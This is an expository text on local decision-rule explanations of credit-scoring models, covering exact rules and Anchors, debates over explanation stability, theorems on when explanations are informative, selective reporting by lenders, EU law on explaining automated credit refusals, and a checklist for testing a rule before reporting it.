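Even an exact rule supports only the claim about other applicants. In the majority vote of 21 trees, the rule that requires "yes" on features 1 to 11 covers the case with "yes" on every feature. The rule has no exceptions, so every other case that meets its conditions also gets the output "yes".

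Changing the features in the rule usually leaves the output the same, though. If feature 1 becomes "no", the score falls from 21 to 19. If ten of the eleven become "no", the score is 11 − 10 = 1, and the output is still "yes". The output changes only when all eleven become "no".

The rule is also poor evidence of which features the model relied on. Each of the 21 trees adds exactly 1 to the score, but the rule leaves out ten of them. An equally exact rule uses features 11 to 21 and shares only feature 11 with the first, so neither is a full list of what the model relied on.

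At least one feature in an exact rule has to change before the outcome can change, but that may not be enough. For example, the earlier model denies young clerks and everyone with a low income. A 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 receives the exact rule "income ≤ 900 → deny". If the clerk gets a raise to 1,000 and applies again, the model still denies the application because the applicant is still a young clerk.

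If an exact rule has no unnecessary conditions, each feature in it can change the model's output for some values of the other features. This is a weak form of reliance, but a rule that has high precision without being exact doesn't guarantee even that its features can affect the output. Suppose a model uses only income and denies applicants who earn less than 900, and nearly all renters earn less than that. The rule "Housing = rented → deny" then has high precision on real applicants, although the model ignores housing.

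### Should similar cases get similar explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that explanations should be stable, for two reasons. An explanation that is valid around a case should stay roughly the same for nearby cases. And if people want to use the explanation to predict what the model will do with similar cases, it has to remain a good approximation of the model on those cases.

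Their experiments show how far explanations can fall short of this. In one, they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that most people wouldn't notice. The network's probability for the correct breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of important pixels looked remarkably different. The experiments tested feature weights and pixel maps but did not test rules.

The argument from validity is weaker for rules because a rule, unlike a feature weight, includes the conditions under which it applies. If a neighbouring case meets those conditions but gets a different rule, that doesn't show that the original rule was wrong.

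The opposing view is that a faithful explanation of an erratic model must be erratic too. *ExSum* (2022), a work on understanding models through local explanations, states that robustness "generally conflicts with correctness". Its example is a decision tree that first checks whether the second feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may test entirely different features.

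Suppose this feature is the number of years at the current address. For applicants with up to three years, the tree refuses those with an income of at most 900. For the rest, it refuses those aged 25 or younger. A 22-year-old with an income of 800 gets a refusal either way, but the path changes at three years:

years at address ≤ 3 and income ≤ 900 → deny

years at address > 3 and age ≤ 25 → deny

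An explainer that traces the path has to switch rules here. But the following rule is also exact, and it is true of the applicant on both sides of the threshold:

income ≤ 900 and age ≤ 25 → deny

An erratic path through the model forces the rule to change if the rule has to describe that path, but a rule that explains the model's outputs can sometimes stay the same.

The argument that unstable rules faithfully reflect an irregular model also gives little support to Anchors and LORE, because neither method traces paths through the model. Anchors can give different rules for exactly the same input and model, and irregularity in the model cannot explain those differences.

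The two sides partly agree. *ExSum* concedes that erratic behaviour is harder to understand, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be robust when the model isn't. They think the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer needs an explanation that includes faults such as the model's strange approval of applicants with incomes between 640 and 645. An analyst who wants to learn why borrowers default should ignore such quirks, and may need explanations that are more stable than the model.

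### When robustness is evidence about the world

In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) argues that robustness matters to the extent that we want explanations to reflect real patterns in the world. Hancox-Li draws on the philosophy of science, where a result counts as robust if several methods that are at least partly independent lead to it.

Agreement between independent methods is good evidence even when no single method is very reliable, partly because they are unlikely to all be wrong at once. If three methods each have a 20% chance of giving a wrong result, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8%.

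Repeated runs of Anchors use different random cases but share the same model, bins and training data, so they are not fully independent. Agreement over 100 runs can rule out sampling noise as the source of a rule, but it can't reveal an error in anything the runs share. Evidence that a rule holds in the world has to come from different models at least, preferably trained on different data.

Many models with very different structures can predict equally well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Hancox-Li cites work by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin, who compared many models of almost equal accuracy on data about repeat offending. In models where race had more importance, criminal history had less. Someone who saw only a model in which race had little importance might wrongly conclude that race was unimportant in the data.

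Hancox-Li also disagrees that unstable explanations are good enough for debugging. They can help a developer check that the model computes what it should. But a developer who wants to improve the model also has to decide which features to build and which data to collect, and an explanation that reflects an accident of one training run is a poor guide to those decisions.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

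Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation reveals about the model. They start with a class F of functions that the model could be, for example all decision trees of depth 3. Someone who sees a prediction f(x), which here means the score, can rule out every function that gives a different score for x. An explanation may rule out more:

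F_predict = all functions g in F with g(x) = f(x)

F_explain = all functions in F_predict for which the same explanation is valid at x

The explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is missing at least one function from F_predict. This is a low bar, because one function fewer may make no practical difference. An explanation is informative only if F_explain is also less complex, as measured by Rademacher complexity:

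Rₙ(F) = average of the largest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢg(xᵢ) over all g in F

Here the xᵢ are n random cases, and each σᵢ is a random label, +1 or −1. The formula measures how well the functions in F can fit random labels. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and F contains trees of every depth, then for any set of labels F contains a tree that fits them perfectly, so the complexity is 1. If F contains a single function, the complexity is 0.

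These definitions exclude some explanations that would pass other tests. If a lender explains a refusal by repeating the model's score, the explanation is perfectly faithful but trivial, because it rules out nothing new.

For Anchors, Günther and colleagues prove three results about single decision trees:

| Possible models | Precision of the rule | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Trees of any depth | below 1 | no |
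| Trees of any depth | exactly 1, with coverage above zero | yes |
| Trees up to a fixed depth | any | yes, for large enough n |

The first two rows have simple proofs. Suppose a rule has a precision of 0.96. For any finite set of cases that meet its conditions, a deep enough tree can give each case its own tiny leaf with any label and still refuse exactly 96% of everyone the rule covers. The rule therefore doesn't reduce the trees' ability to fit noise. If the precision is 1, a tree can't approve anyone the rule covers.

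"Informative" is a yes-or-no property, so an explanation can be informative even if it reduces the complexity very little. For example, an exact rule with a coverage of 0.04 lowers the complexity only from 1 to 0.98. On average, 4% of the random cases meet the rule's conditions, and half of those have a random label that contradicts the rule. A tree can score at best near zero on that 2%.

An "uninformative" rule can also be useful. If a lender correctly reports a precision of 0.96, we can expect the model to refuse about 96 out of 100 randomly chosen applicants who meet the rule's conditions. Rademacher complexity doesn't capture this, because calculating it involves choosing the best-fitting function after drawing the cases. Günther and colleagues conclude that, without further assurances about the model or the explanation, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local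 explanations. That seems too strong for rules with a known precision, although such a rule can't guarantee the prediction for any particular applicant.

The theorems don't cover boosted ensembles directly. One can rewrite an ensemble as a single tree, but for 100 trees of depth 6, that tree may need a depth of up to 600. The proof for trees of limited depth uses enough cases that the tree needs every leaf, which at depth 600 means about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ cases. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about a typical boosted model. The argument for exact rules is more useful because it depends on the guaranteed region, not the tree's size.

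Günther and colleagues also show that stability can itself be information. They call an explanation E locally stable if, for all points y and z within a distance r of x,

‖E(f, y) − E(f, z)‖ ≤ δ × ‖y − z‖

and if the person receiving the explanation also knows r and δ. For differentiable functions with bounded gradients, a gradient explanation is not informative by itself, but it becomes informative with this guarantee. Knowing the gradient at one point and how fast it can change limits the function's values throughout the surrounding area.

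The two-unit ReLU network shows how much the radius matters. The network isn't differentiable at its facets, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the gradient describes it exactly up to the nearest facet. That distance is equivalent to about 250 units of income for the 22-year-old, but only about 8 units for the 40-year-old with an income of 390.

This result doesn't apply directly to rules. The definition requires a single explanation for each case, but several Anchors rules can be valid at once. It also requires a guarantee for every point in the area, which testing a few nearby inputs can't provide. The closest equivalent for a rule is a proof that it has no exceptions in its range.

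The same distinction applies to claims about what would change the outcome. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different prediction, and most software returns this kind. A strong counterfactual is the nearest such input, so everything closer has the original prediction. Günther and colleagues prove that strong counterfactuals are informative even for trees of unlimited depth, while weak ones are not. A weak counterfactual can still be useful to an applicant. If the model approves the same application with an income of 1,050, the applicant knows that this change alone is enough for approval.

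### What each kind of instability rules out

When two runs on the same applicant and model produce different rules, neither rule is the sole reason for the refusal, though both may be correct about other applicants. If each has a precision of 0.96 on fresh cases, the lender has two valid rules and no basis for presenting just one as the explanation. If one has a precision of only 0.80, it probably came from sampling noise. A lender who runs the explainer only once can't know whether there is a second rule.

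Input instability limits how far we can generalize a rule's reason to similar cases. Suppose an applicant's rule contains "income ≤ 900" when their income is 890 and "income ≤ 1,400" when it is 910. The lender can't say that 900 is an important limit for similar applicants, because the model may treat both incomes the same. Hancox-Li adds that all data have finite precision. If the lender rounds incomes to the nearest 50, both become 900, and the lender can't tell which rule applies to the applicant's actual income.

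If a rule changes when the model is retrained, it doesn't support conclusions about borrowers in general. When one model's rule uses income and the rule for an equally accurate retrained model uses debt, neither rule shows that low earners or people in debt are more likely to default. The original rule still correctly describes the original model, which is what matters to someone who wants to challenge a refusal by that model.

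Measuring the old rule's precision on the new model can show what has changed. If the precision has fallen, as it did for "x₁ ≥ 0.8" when retraining tilted the boundary in the unit square, the rule has become less accurate. If the precision is the same, the old rule is still acceptable, and the explainer has only returned a different one.

A rule can be stable across refits without reflecting a real pattern. If the lender's records understate the incomes of self-employed people, every model trained on them will learn that error, and every rule may reflect it.

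### Choosing the convenient rule

When many rules are valid, a company can choose which one to report. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider companies whose interests conflict with those of the people they assess, and who want both an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. They argue that the lack of a single correct explanation gives such a company enough freedom to get both, even without manipulating a particular explainer. Two of these researchers also worked on the informativeness theorems, so the two works are not fully independent.

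The majority vote shows how much freedom a lender can have in choosing which explanation to report. Suppose one of the 21 features is the applicant's postcode, which the lender would rather not mention. Of the 352,716 sufficient reasons, 167,960 leave it out, so the lender can report one of these every time, and each rule will be exact. It could keep as many as ten features out of every explanation in this way.

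An auditor who sees many explanations might notice that the postcode never appears. If the lender chose at random among the valid rules, the postcode would be missing from 48% of explanations, and the chance that it would be missing from 20 in a row would be less than one in a million. But its absence doesn't prove intent, because an exact explainer that always tries to drop the postcode first would also never mention it. The auditor would have to know how the explainer chooses between rules.

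If changing a single feature can change the prediction, every sufficient reason includes that feature, so a lender that uses exact rules can't leave it out. Anchors allows rules with exceptions, so a lender that uses it may be able to omit the feature.

A company can also choose between models. Rudin regards the Rashomon effect as an advantage because experts can pick a model that fits what they know about the subject. Hancox-Li objects that expert knowledge will rarely narrow the choice to one model. The company can then choose the model whose explanations look best, which Hancox-Li calls a moral hazard.

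Selective explanations can make people more willing to accept a model. Hancox-Li describes a study in which Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani explained a model for bail decisions in several ways, all of which matched its predictions about equally well. Participants found the model much more acceptable when the explanation left out race and gender.

### Credit refusals in EU law

In the EU, a refused applicant can have a legal right to an explanation, and a local decision rule may not satisfy it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

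On 27 February 2025, the court ruled that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This right, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers decisions based solely on automated processing and exists mainly to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The exact rule for a large ReLU network, with hundreds of weighted conditions, would presumably fail for the same reason.

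The court also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A rule doesn't show that by itself. It is also weak evidence of what the model did with CK's data, which is what the words "actually applied" concern. The court didn't discuss local decision rules, so applying its wording to them is an inference. But if a lender sends only "income ≤ 900 → deny" to an applicant who would also have been refused for being a young clerk, it hasn't told the applicant how to get a different result.

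An explanation also has to address the actual outcome. According to the Austrian court, the information CK received suggested very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found the opposite. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual result. The original LORE can similarly explain the wrong outcome when its tree and the model disagree about an applicant.

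Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that considers the required information secret must give it to the responsible authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An authority could therefore, in principle, examine evidence that the applicant doesn't receive.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also provides a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would be appropriate under the Act. This is the opinion of computer scientists, not a legal ruling, and it depends on their strict definition of an informative explanation.

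### How to test a rule before reporting it

A lender or auditor can find out which claims a rule supports by combining several checks:

1. Run the explainer at least 30 times on the same case and model, with a new seed each time. A rule that appears in 10% of runs then has a 96% chance of turning up at least once. Record how often each rule and each feature appears.

2. Make small changes to the input, no larger than ordinary errors in the data, and discard any that alter the predicted class. For categories, where small changes make little sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare real cases from the test data instead. Run the explainer as often on each changed input as on the original. Only variation beyond that of the repeated runs counts as input instability. Check as well whether the original rule is still true of the changed case.

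3. Measure the rule's precision on real cases that neither the training nor the explainer used. With 5,000 such cases and a coverage of 0.04, about 200 will meet the conditions. If the model refuses 192 of them, the precision is 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.92 to 0.98. Narrowing this to one percentage point either way would take about 37,000 cases.

4. Where the model is small enough, use a solver to search for exceptions. Checking one rule requires only part of the work of finding a sufficient reason. If the only exceptions are people who couldn't exist, the rule can still be useful, but the lender can't call it a guarantee.

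5. Change the features in the rule, first one at a time and then together, and record the model's output. This tests directly whether a different income or job would have led to approval.

6. Before drawing conclusions about borrowers in general, refit the model on resampled data and measure the same rule's precision under each new model. Then run the explainer on the refitted models to see which other rules appear.

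The report should include the rule and how it varies. Hancox-Li argues that someone who receives one explanation, without being told that many others would have served equally well, lacks crucial information. But a long list of alternatives may not help an applicant. When Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people a tool for exploring different explanations of a model, most didn't trust it. The applicant needs a short summary, though an auditor can use the full results.

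For the 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, the auditor's version might state that the rule "income ≤ 900" appeared in 17 of 30 runs and "age ≤ 25 and job = clerk" in the other 13, and that a solver found no exceptions to either rule. The applicant's version could read, "We refused your application because your income is 900 or less, and also because you are a clerk aged 25 or younger. A higher income alone would not have changed the decision, but an income above 900 in a different job would have."
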